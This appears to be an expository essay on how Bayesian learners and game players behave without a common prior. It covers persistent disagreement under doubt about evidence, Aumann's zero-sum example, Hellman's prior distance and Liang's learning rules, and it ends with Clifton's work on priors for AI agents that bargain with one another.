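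The paper assumes that Tom and Vera know each other's priors and that neither changes their mind because the other's differs. So Tom doesn't reconsider when he learns how Vera reads the gauge. This is fair because the claim under test is that shared observation will make people's beliefs agree. If they deferred to each other's priors, some of that agreement would come from deference instead of observation.

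Shared signals can also increase disagreement. The 2006 paper proves that, under full support, there are always some initial beliefs from which disagreement about the state must grow. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, finds a similar effect even when people agree about every likelihood. Suppose the best policy on each of two issues, economics and immigration, is either liberal or conservative. One person gives probability 3/8 to liberal on both, 1/8 to conservative on both, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. Another has the same figures with liberal and conservative swapped. Both then learn, from evidence that favours neither side, that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's probability for the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and the second's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Danenberg shows that this polarization can persist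 under infinitely many public signals, provided that the signals cannot distinguish the true state from at least one other state.

### Very small doubts

With full support, Vera and Tom are certain not to agree perfectly. This would hardly matter if small doubts about the gauge caused only small disagreements. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues let the doubts shrink towards zero, so that the model comes arbitrarily close to the standard one.

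As doubts about the meaning of the evidence vanish, each person becomes nearly certain that they will end up knowing the state. But for every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct vanishingly small doubts under which both people are nearly certain in advance that a substantial disagreement between them will last for ever.

A numerical example illustrates their construction. A reading is right if it is a in state A or b in state B. Vera thinks the gauge is right about 76% of the time, and Tom thinks about 74%. Each gives probability 0.99 to the gauge's accuracy being within half a percentage point of their own figure, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly between 0 and 1. Vera's prior probability for A is 2/3, and Tom's is 1/3.

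Suppose a turns up in 76% of readings. Vera's density at 0.76 is 99.01 for state A and 0.01 for state B, so she becomes almost certain of A. Tom expected a frequency between 0.735 and 0.745 in state A, or between 0.255 and 0.265 in state B. Since 0.76 is outside both ranges, his density there is 0.01 in either state and his likelihood ratio is 1. He concludes that the gauge is uninformative and returns to his initial belief of 1/3. If the frequency is 0.74, Tom learns the state and Vera returns to 2/3. At every frequency at least one of them fails to learn, and their final beliefs are about a third apart or more.

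Before taking any readings, Vera thinks it 99% likely that the frequency will convince her but not Tom. Tom thinks the same with the roles reversed. Agreement requires Vera to expect both that she will learn the state and that Tom will learn it from the frequencies she thinks likely.

An obvious objection is that Tom's beliefs are contrived, since he would treat a frequency of 0.74 as decisive and 0.76 as worthless. The result shows only that some small doubts have this effect, while others do not. If Vera and Tom had the same doubts around the same figure, they would almost certainly end up agreeing. Acemoglu and colleagues reply in part with a second construction, in which additional a's never count against state A. Disagreement can still persist there, but each person expects it in only one of the two states. This conclusion is weaker, and the construction still depends on sharp jumps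 in what people consider likely.

### Thin and fat tails

To model more ordinary doubts, Acemoglu and colleagues require that, as the doubts shrink, the density ratios converge uniformly near the frequencies people expect. This excludes the narrow bands. Agreement then persists under small doubts if and only if, for every state, each person would also become convinced of that state after seeing the frequency the other expects in it.

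Their leading example shows what this depends on. Each person thinks that the gauge's accuracy is their central figure plus an error, η/m. The error has the same bell-like shape for everyone, and the doubts vanish as m grows. Suppose that Vera's central figure is 0.9, Tom's is 0.6, and a turns up in 90% of readings. Vera is convinced of A. Tom is surprised either way. If the state is A, his figure of 0.6 was wrong by 0.3. If it is B, he expected a to turn up 40% of the time and was wrong by 0.5. Which explanation he prefers, and how strongly, depends on how fast he thinks large errors become improbable:

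- If η has a normal distribution, his ratio f_B/f_A is exp(−m² × (0.5² − 0.3²)/2), or exp(−0.08m²). That is about 0.0003 when m is 10, and it falls rapidly towards zero. Tom is convinced of A too.
- If the density of η falls off in proportion to 1/η², his ratio stays near (0.5/0.3)^(−2) = 0.36 however large m becomes. Starting from 1/2, he ends at 1/1.36, or about 0.74.

In this example, vanishingly small doubts generally don't prevent agreement when the tails of the distribution shrink exponentially, as in the normal and exponential distributions. They do prevent it when the tails shrink polynomially, as in the Pareto and Student's t distributions. Someone who thinks that errors are normally distributed but doesn't know their variance will have beliefs that follow a t distribution. So people who are unsure how large errors tend to be may well have tails that prevent agreement.

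The size of the disagreement, however, depends on how far apart the central figures are. If they are 0.76 and 0.74, with the same inverse-square tails, Tom's ratio at 0.76 is (0.5/0.02)^(−2) = 1/625, and he ends at 0.998, whereas he ended at 1/3 with the narrow bands around the same two figures. Small doubts of the more natural kind therefore leave people far apart only if they had quite different ideas of how reliable the source was.

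### A long period of near-agreement

An endless run of signals is itself an idealisation, and one may reasonably object that only finite records matter. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the standard model leads to agreement, beliefs in a model with small enough doubts will also stay close for as long a middle period as one likes. In the example with the bands around 0.76 and 0.74, if a turns up in 76% of readings, Tom's belief in A develops as follows:

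| Readings | Tom's probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.33 |

Vera's probability is above 0.999 from the hundredth reading on. After 1,000 readings, Tom can easily attribute the difference between 74% and 76% to chance. After 20,000, the record is more than six standard deviations from his figure, and he stops trusting the gauge. A model with a common prior would describe Vera and Tom well for several thousand readings.

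The period can be much shorter. Acemoglu and colleagues plot the disagreement that people with these initial beliefs would expect in a version of the example. It falls at first, then rises towards 5/9, which is more than the initial 1/3. The limit is 5/9 because Vera gives probability 2/3 to state A, where the final gap will be 2/3, and 1/3 to state B, where it will be 1/3. Even when people know the probabilities to three digits, the expected disagreement starts rising rapidly after only about 30 observations. The timing depends on how much their central figures differ. If Vera's is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.6, both have doubts and bands of 0.001, and 90% of readings are a, Tom's belief in A reaches about 0.97 after 20 readings and falls back to about 0.50 after 40.

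Expecting to disagree later can also affect what people do now. Suppose Tom owns an asset that pays a dollar if the state is A, and Vera can make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer either now or after the readings. If she buys now at his valuation of 1/3, she expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If she expects both of them to learn the state, waiting gains her nothing, because the price will then equal what the asset is worth. But if she expects to learn the state while Tom returns to 1/3, she sees a 2/3 chance of buying a dollar for 1/3, an expected gain of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so she waits. Acemoglu and colleagues use this to show that public information can delay trade. But in their example, infinitely many signals arrive between the two dates. With figures of 0.76 and 0.74 and only a thousand readings, Vera would expect Tom to learn the state too, and she would buy at once.

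### Whether anyone should rule frequencies out

Lasting disagreement depends mostly on the assumption of full support. If Vera and Tom consider the same frequencies possible in each state, and no frequency possible in both state A and state B, they will certainly agree in the end, whatever their densities. Acemoglu and colleagues defend full support partly by describing how people behave without it. People who are certain of a frequency, as Alice and Bob once were, keep forecasting it and attribute any mismatch with the record to chance.

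They also argue that large amounts of favourable evidence should raise suspicion. Suppose a university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. She will be impressed by a candidate with three papers there, and more so by one with five. If the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may well suspect a weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they will doubt their instruments.

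These examples are good reasons for letting people doubt their sources, but they do not show that every frequency should be possible in every state. When Vera and Tom knew the share of duds in each kind of crate, only two long-run frequencies were possible. Still, people who rule out different frequencies can end up disagreeing. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, Vera thinks that the gauge is right between 75% and 100% of the time in either state. Tom agrees about state A but is sure that in state B the gauge is right at least 99% of the time. If 24.5% of readings are a, Vera becomes certain of B. Tom considers that long-run frequency impossible in both states, but chance would explain it more easily in state A, so he becomes certain of A.

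Acemoglu and colleagues' result also concerns a state that nobody ever checks. Suppose Vera and Tom had used the same gauge on earlier crates and opened them afterwards, and that it had been right in 75 of 100 readings in each state. At a frequency of 0.6, this record would multiply both people's ratios f_B/f_A by (0.4/0.6)^50, or about one in 600 million, apart from some rescaling of the densities. Ratios of 1/9 and 3 would both become negligible, and both people would be sure of A. So shared sampling can still justify a common prior if people have often learned the answer in comparable cases. Intelligence analysts and economists who study one-off policies rarely have, and the result weakens the argument from experience most in cases like theirs.

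### Certain but wrong

Tom went wrong because he was open to doubt about the gauge's accuracy. If he had been certain that it was right 74% of the time, he would have learned the state, because a frequency of 0.76 would still have been far more probable in state A than in state B.

In *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2018) study people who learn from signals and from their predecessors' actions, but who may be certain of a wrong model of how this evidence arises. They prove that people whose models are approximately correct almost surely learn the state, even if their models differ. If the models differ enough, beliefs may converge to different states, even though everyone sees everyone else's actions.

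Nearly correct models, however, are safe only in some settings. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) describes work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who found that small misperceptions of other people's types can prevent social learning. The paper also finds a similar weakness when people are slightly wrong about which earlier actions they get to see. Someone who doesn't see a predecessor's action may take this as a sign that the predecessor did a particular thing, and the error persists. Arbitrarily small mistakes of this kind can destroy learning, even though people would learn under either the actual sampling process or the one they assume, if they understood it correctly. *Fragility* is perhaps best read as a similar warning that near-certainty doesn't guarantee near-agreement.

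Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* examines decision-makers who compare their model with rivals, and finds that a wrong model can survive against the correct one even with unlimited data. A simple wrong model with a firmly held prior can be more durable than a complicated correct one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes a finding that when people's own actions determine what they observe, a patient person with a mistaken prior may never reach a stable belief, although a short-sighted one does.

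### Where the uncertainty comes from

Learning is sometimes possible despite uncertainty about sources. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) assume that each signal comes from a new source, drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. A learner who never finds out which source produced which signal will still learn a two-valued state, provided that no source is misleading and the average source is informative. Such a learner needs more data than one who knows the sources, but by a factor of at most roughly 1/ε, where ε measures how far the average source is from being useless. The uncertainty averages out here, unlike in the case of Vera and Tom's gauge, whose single unknown accuracy affects every reading in the same way.

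Messages relayed by many people have the same problem as the gauge. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, model a game of telephone in which each person who relays a 0 or a 1 may change it by mistake. Suppose the state is 1, messages travel 20 steps, and people mistakenly change 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s 10% of the time. About 50.6% of the messages that arrive will be 1s. But the same percentage would arrive if the state were 0 and people changed 0s to 1s 10.45% of the time, while still changing 1s to 0s 10% of the time. A learner who knows the error rates exactly can learn the state from enough messages. With even slight uncertainty about the ratio between the two rates, a learner far enough from the original sources learns almost nothing, however many messages arrive.

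Jackson and colleagues stress that this happens to perfect Bayesians with a common prior, and that people at different distances from the sources will end up with different beliefs. Harsanyi would accept this kind of disagreement, since it comes from differences in what people have heard. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, the two people have heard exactly the same things.

Learners may also fail to produce the evidence that would show them what their data mean. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider someone who chooses x, observes y = α + βx plus noise, and learns α and β by Bayes' rule, with a correct model and a prior that rules nothing out. Suppose a firm's sales are really 10 + 2x, where x is its advertising, and advertising costs x²/2. If the firm maximizes its expected profit each month, it will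 choose x equal to its estimate of β. If it believes that sales are 11 + x, it will choose x = 1 and expect sales of 12, which matches its actual average. It earns 11.5 a month when it could earn 12 with x = 2.

Each new estimate changes the firm's advertising a little and so produces new evidence, but Kaji and colleagues prove that this is not enough for the firm to correct itself. Small revisions produce even smaller amounts of information, and under mild conditions on the decision rule the firm's estimate of β almost surely converges to a wrong value. Two firms with the same prior, model and market can settle on different beliefs because of chance variation in their sales. Their records differ, as did those of the people who stayed out of a market and the people who entered it, but here neither firm started with a reason to avoid any action.

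People could also try to agree on what the evidence means by discussing it. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) model people who repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs and, separately, their neighbours' likelihoods, and who update on private signals in between. Everyone's likelihoods converge to a single shared reading, and everyone then becomes confident of whichever hypothesis best fits the group's data under that reading. The group acquires the common likelihoods that Vera and Tom lacked, but the shared reading reflects the views of the most influential people. Suppose a vaccine clearly reduces severe illness, but the most influential people think that an effective vaccine would leave almost no vaccinated patients in hospital. The whole population may then decide that the vaccine does not work, even though it would have reached the right answer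 if people had shared only their beliefs about whether it works. People in the model cannot check their likelihoods against data, so it probably overstates how long such a mistake would last where people can find out the truth in similar cases.

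## Modelling games without a common prior

Two people can watch the same gauge forever and still disagree about the crate. An economist could model them by giving them different priors. Few do, and one practical reason is that models with different priors seem to predict too little.

Aumann makes this argument in the 1987 paper that derives correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior. If the priors may differ, his proof still works but yields only a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given their own information and prior. Aumann grants that the idea is mathematically consistent but objects that its results are "far less sharp".

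### A game in which both players expect to win

His example is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table gives the row player's winnings:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can be sure of winning at least 1 by choosing Top, and the column player can be sure of losing no more than 1 by choosing Left. We would expect rational players to make these choices, and Top with Left is the only correlated equilibrium. The row player's expected payoff must therefore be at least 1 and the column player's at least −1. Under a common prior, the two expected payoffs add up to zero, so they must be exactly 1 and −1.

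Now let the players have these priors, which both give probability zero to every outcome involving Top or Left:

| Outcome | Row player's prior | Column player's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, Centre | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Middle, Right | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Bottom, Centre | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Bottom, Right | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When the row player chooses Middle, he thinks the column player has chosen Centre with probability 2/3. He expects

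2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3

from Middle, 2 from Top and −3 from Bottom, so he has no reason to change. If he chooses Bottom, he thinks Right has probability 2/3, and the same sum gives 3 again. When the column player chooses Centre, she thinks the row player has chosen Bottom with probability 2/3. She expects to win 3 with Centre and 2 with Left, and to lose 3 with Right. If she chooses Right, she thinks Middle has probability 2/3 and again expects 3. So neither player wants to deviate, and each expects to win 3 in a game where their winnings always add up to zero.

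Suppose each player has a private lamp that shows red or green. The row player chooses Middle on red and Bottom on green, and the column player chooses Centre on red and Right on green. Both think each lamp is equally likely to show either colour, but the row player thinks the lamps match two thirds of the time, and the column player thinks they match one third of the time. They disagree only about how often the lamps match, and they are using the game to bet on it.

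If the row player were almost certain that the lamps match, and the column player almost certain that they do not, each would expect to win nearly 9, the most that anyone can win. An action is weakly dominated if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. Aumann states that, more generally, any two-player game without such actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player expects a payoff as close as one likes to that player's highest payoff in the game. It also has one in which both players think every outcome is possible. Aumann objects that these equilibria hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse. He reports that economists took little notice of them, or of Harsanyi's inconsistent games, apparently because they found the analysis too inconclusive to use.

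### What differing priors still rule out

Aumann's players would probably not keep their priors for long if they played repeatedly and saw each other's choices. Suppose the lamps match with frequency q, whatever the colour. The row player expects 9q − 9(1 − q) from Middle or Bottom, which beats the 2 from Top only if q is above 11/18 (about 0.61). The column player needs q to be below 7/18 (about 0.39). No frequency can meet both conditions, so at least one player will move to the safe action. The other's best reply is then the safe action too, and they end up at Top and Left. In this game, shared sampling would restore the sharp prediction without anyone having to assume a common prior.

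Without repetition, whether an economist should expect Top and Left depends on beliefs that nobody could check. Both players think all four combinations of colours possible, so by Lipman's result a model with a common prior can match their beliefs about the lamps up to any finite level. The prediction then depends on their beliefs beyond that level.

Some predictions need no common prior. In a prisoner's dilemma from the same paper by Aumann, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better by 4 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so no prior could lead a rational player to cooperate. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best choice under some belief that gives weight only to the other players' rationalizable actions. If it is common knowledge that everyone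 is rational, players will choose rationalizable actions whether or not their priors agree. This excludes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it excludes nothing in the zero-sum game, where every action is a best reply to something the other player might do.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) credits Morris, and the economist Douglas Bernheim before him, with resisting the claim that "anything can happen" once priors differ. The no-trade theorem supports their position, since it allows traders to disagree about the states as long as they share the likelihoods. But such examples don't show how much predictive power a modeller loses by allowing a given disagreement.

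### Measuring the distance from a common prior

Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, gives a measure of how far two people's beliefs are from having a common prior. It has three steps:

1. For each person, collect every prior that would lead, after updating, to the beliefs that the person now holds in each state.
2. Take the distance between two priors to be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. This is also the most by which they can differ about the probability of any event.
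3. The *prior distance*, ε, is the smallest distance between a prior in the first person's collection and a prior in the second's.

If common knowledge does not divide the states into separate groups, the prior distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when a common prior exists. Hellman proves that if the prior distance is ε and two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most ε. Aumann's agreement theorem is the case ε = 0. Similarly, it cannot be common knowledge that both people expect to gain more from a bet than ε times half the difference between its highest and lowest payments.

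In the zero-sum game, every prior in the row player's collection gives the lamps a 2/3 probability of matching, and every prior in the column player's gives 1/3. The prior distance is therefore at least 1/3, and the two priors in the table are exactly that far apart. Payments run from −9 to 9, so the bound on what both can expect to gain is 1/3 × 9 = 3, which Aumann's players reach. For both to expect nearly 9, the prior distance would have to be nearly 1. So the freedom Aumann complained of is proportional to the disagreement the modeller assumes.

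The bound is much tighter for Gul's example, in which Vera has looked in the crate and Tom's probability that it is bad is either 0.4 or 0.5. The two nearest priors, in 22nds, are:

| | Tom's probability of "bad" is 0.4 | Tom's probability of "bad" is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crate bad | Vera 5, Tom 4 | Vera 5, Tom 6 |
| Crate sound | Vera 6, Tom 6 | Vera 6, Tom 6 |

They differ only in the top row, and the prior distance is 1/22. For any ticket that pays between 0 and 22 cents, as the one in that example did, Vera's and Tom's commonly known valuations can be at most one cent apart. Theirs were 11 and 12 cents, so a fee of more than half a cent each would have stopped the trade. A modeller who used a common prior for these two would be wrong only about very cheap transactions.

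Hellman's measure uses only present beliefs, and its bound can be tighter than one based on people's actual histories. In the earlier example with two players and five states, the posteriors could have come from either one shared prior or two different ones. Even if the players' original priors were 0.1 apart, the prior distance is zero and they cannot openly disagree about anything.

The prior distance can only fall as people learn more. Finer information means that a wider range of priors would fit a person's beliefs, so each collection grows and the gap between them cannot widen. Suppose that whenever the column player's lamp shows red, someone also tells her the colour of the row player's lamp. The following prior, in 15ths, now fits everyone's beliefs:

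| | Column lamp red | Column lamp green |
|---|---|---|
| Row lamp red | 8 | 4 |
| Row lamp green | 1 | 2 |

The row player still thinks the lamps match with probability 2/3, whichever colour he sees. When the column player sees green, she still thinks the lamps differ with probability 2/3. But there is no longer any bet that they commonly know they both want to make. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) derives a limit on how many such steps of learning are needed before a common prior exists, whatever the initial beliefs. The limit depends only on how finely people's information divided the states at the start.

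This is a reason for caution about the measure. The two players still disagree about the lamps, and would presumably give the same answers as before if asked how often lamps like these match. A prior distance of zero shows that a disagreement cannot lead to a commonly acceptable bet, which is less than most people mean by agreement. That may be enough for a modeller who mainly wants to know whether people will trade.

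### Players as statisticians

Hellman's bounds start from beliefs that the modeller already knows. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2019) instead models people who form their beliefs from the same public data by different methods. A *learning rule* is any procedure that turns a record of data into a belief about the state, such as Bayesian updating from a particular prior, a regression, or taking the average or the median.

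The players commonly know a set of reasonable rules for forming beliefs from data. A belief is plausible if some rule in the set produces it from the observed data. Liang assumes that every player holds a plausible belief, is certain that the others do, is certain that they are certain of this, and so on. Nobody needs to know which rule anyone else uses. If the set contains only one rule, Bayesian updating from one prior, then everyone holds the same belief after seeing the data and is certain that the others hold it too. This is the common prior assumption applied to public evidence. With a larger set, people can openly disagree about the same data, but only as much as the rules' results differ.

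Liang then measures how confident an economist should be that an action is rationalizable, using two probabilities calculated over the data that might turn up. The lower is the probability that the action is rationalizable for every belief the assumption permits, and the upper is the probability that it is rationalizable for at least one of them. The two are equal when there is only one rule.

In one of Liang's examples, two governors face an epidemic with growth rate β. A strong lockdown costs a state 1. If both states impose one, they suppress the disease, and otherwise each also suffers a loss of β. A strong lockdown is therefore worth imposing only if β is above 1 and the other governor imposes one as well. Suppose that β is really 2 and that both governors see the same measurements, each equal to β plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A governor's rule is to average the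 measurements together with a starting guess, which counts as one more measurement. The reasonable starting guesses run from −1 to 1. The probabilities that a strong lockdown is rationalizable work out as follows:

| Measurements | For every permitted belief | For some permitted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

If both governors were known to start from a guess of 0, each row would have a single figure, such as 0.88 after three measurements. The range shows how much the prediction depends on knowing how they reason.

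Without a common prior, a governor can also fear that the other reads the same measurements differently, which a common prior rules out. Suppose three measurements add up to 4.5. A governor with a prior mean of 1 estimates β at 5.5/4, or about 1.4, and would like a joint lockdown. A governor with a prior mean of −1 would estimate it at 3.5/4, or about 0.9, and would refuse. The first may therefore choose the weak policy, despite thinking the disease dangerous, for fear that the other has the lower prior.

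In Liang's other main example, a seller pays a fee to enter a market where a buyer can purchase his good at a fixed price. If they share a belief about the good's value, both can be willing to trade only when that believed value equals the price. The seller would then gain nothing from the sale and lose the fee, so he stays out. Suppose instead that they judge the good from a record of earlier ones. A good is valuable if each of its attributes, measured from −1 to 1, falls within a certain range, but nobody knows the ranges. The true ranges run from −0.1 to 0.1, and the seller's good scores zero on every attribute.

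When goods have one attribute, people can still disagree about the good unless they have seen valuable goods on both sides of zero. The upper probability for entering the market is about 0.60 after 20 goods and about 0.01 after 100. With ten attributes and 20 goods, Liang puts it at 0.99, because so few goods meet all ten conditions that the record almost certainly contains no valuable ones. The lower probability is always zero, since the two people might agree. Complex evidence therefore makes speculative trade more plausible, even when all of it is public.

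### What happens as the data grow

Liang assumes that all the rules would lead to the same belief given unlimited data. This limiting belief can serve as a common prior, and the learning argument implies that an economist should adopt it at once. Liang proves that doing so is safe for large amounts of data if the rules also approach the limit uniformly, so that even the slowest gets close by some definite point. Both probabilities then tend to 1 for an action that is strictly best in the chain of reasoning that supports it at the limit, and to 0 for an action that is not rationalizable at the limit.

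The condition can fail even when every rule would lead to the right belief given enough data. Suppose a good is worth 1 or 0, and people see signals that are right with some fixed frequency. Each rule consists of a starting probability for the value 1, anywhere between 0 and 1, and an assumed accuracy, anywhere between 1/2 and 1. After 1,000 signals, 750 of them favourable, someone who assumes an accuracy of 0.75 multiplies the odds by 3^500. Someone who assumes 0.501 multiplies them by (0.501/0.499)^500, or about 7.4, and after starting at 0.01 still gives the value 1 a probability of only 7%. More data would persuade this person, but the set always contains another rule that requires even more. In the trade game the range for entering therefore widens to everything between 0 and 1 and stays there, although the limiting belief rules entry out. The problem disappears if the rules must assume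 an accuracy of at least 2/3 and start between 1/4 and 3/4, because ten more favourable than unfavourable signals then raise everyone's probability for the value 1 above 0.99.

An earlier version, Liang (2018), makes the same point with two investors who forecast demand by fitting curves to past sales. If they may use polynomials of any degree, some curve will fit the record perfectly and still predict a disaster, so no amount of data makes joint investment a safe prediction. If the degree has a limit, but one high enough to include the true curve, enough data makes the prediction safe. If all the permitted curves are too simple, the investors may never agree on the level of future demand, but they can still agree that it will be positive, which is all they need to know to invest.

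Liang's players must still have the set of rules in common, though Liang shows that near-certainty about it is enough. An economist will seldom know what the set is, and the conclusions depend heavily on how wide it is. Liang's approach improves on Aumann's choice between one prior and any priors at all because the modeller has to say how much disagreement the evidence allows. The modeller can then ask whether 20 or 100 goods would have been enough to remove that disagreement.

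### Agents from different designers

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) discusses a case in which someone could choose the priors. Different developers may build AI agents that later bargain with one another, and nothing ensures that these agents will start with the same beliefs about each other's private information.

Experience might not make the players' beliefs converge. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* describes a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder has always refused offers below 20%. The responder may be willing to give up 15% of the sum out of dislike of unfairness and another 5% in the hope of better offers later, or 5% out of dislike of unfairness and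 15% in the hope of better offers. Both accounts fit any number of past refusals equally well. If everyone knows that the next round is the last, only the dislike of unfairness matters, so the responder will accept anything above 15% on the first account and anything above 5% on the second. A proposer whose prior gives the second account a probability of 0.9 will offer just over 5%. If the first account is true, the responder will refuse and both will get nothing.

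Differing priors are more dangerous when players can make threats. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It will give in only if it thinks the chance that the threatener has committed itself is at least 20%. If the threatener believes the target puts that chance at 30%, but the target puts it at 10%, the threatener will commit itself, the target will refuse, and both will get their worst outcome. In Clifton's model, a common prior prevents this. If both used 10%, the threatener would expect a refusal and make no threat, and if both used 30%, the target would give in. The second result avoids disaster but is hardly fair to the target, so the designers would also have to care which prior they chose.

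Clifton suggests that designers could agree on a procedure for turning jointly observed data into a shared probability, at least for dangerous encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target would gain by understating its own belief. One commenter replied that designers who can cooperate this far could fix the priors exactly, so the difficulty arises only when agents do not know whom they are dealing with. Another answered that agents can know a good deal about their partners and still fail to coordinate, because designers may be able to settle far fewer cases in advance than their agents will meet.
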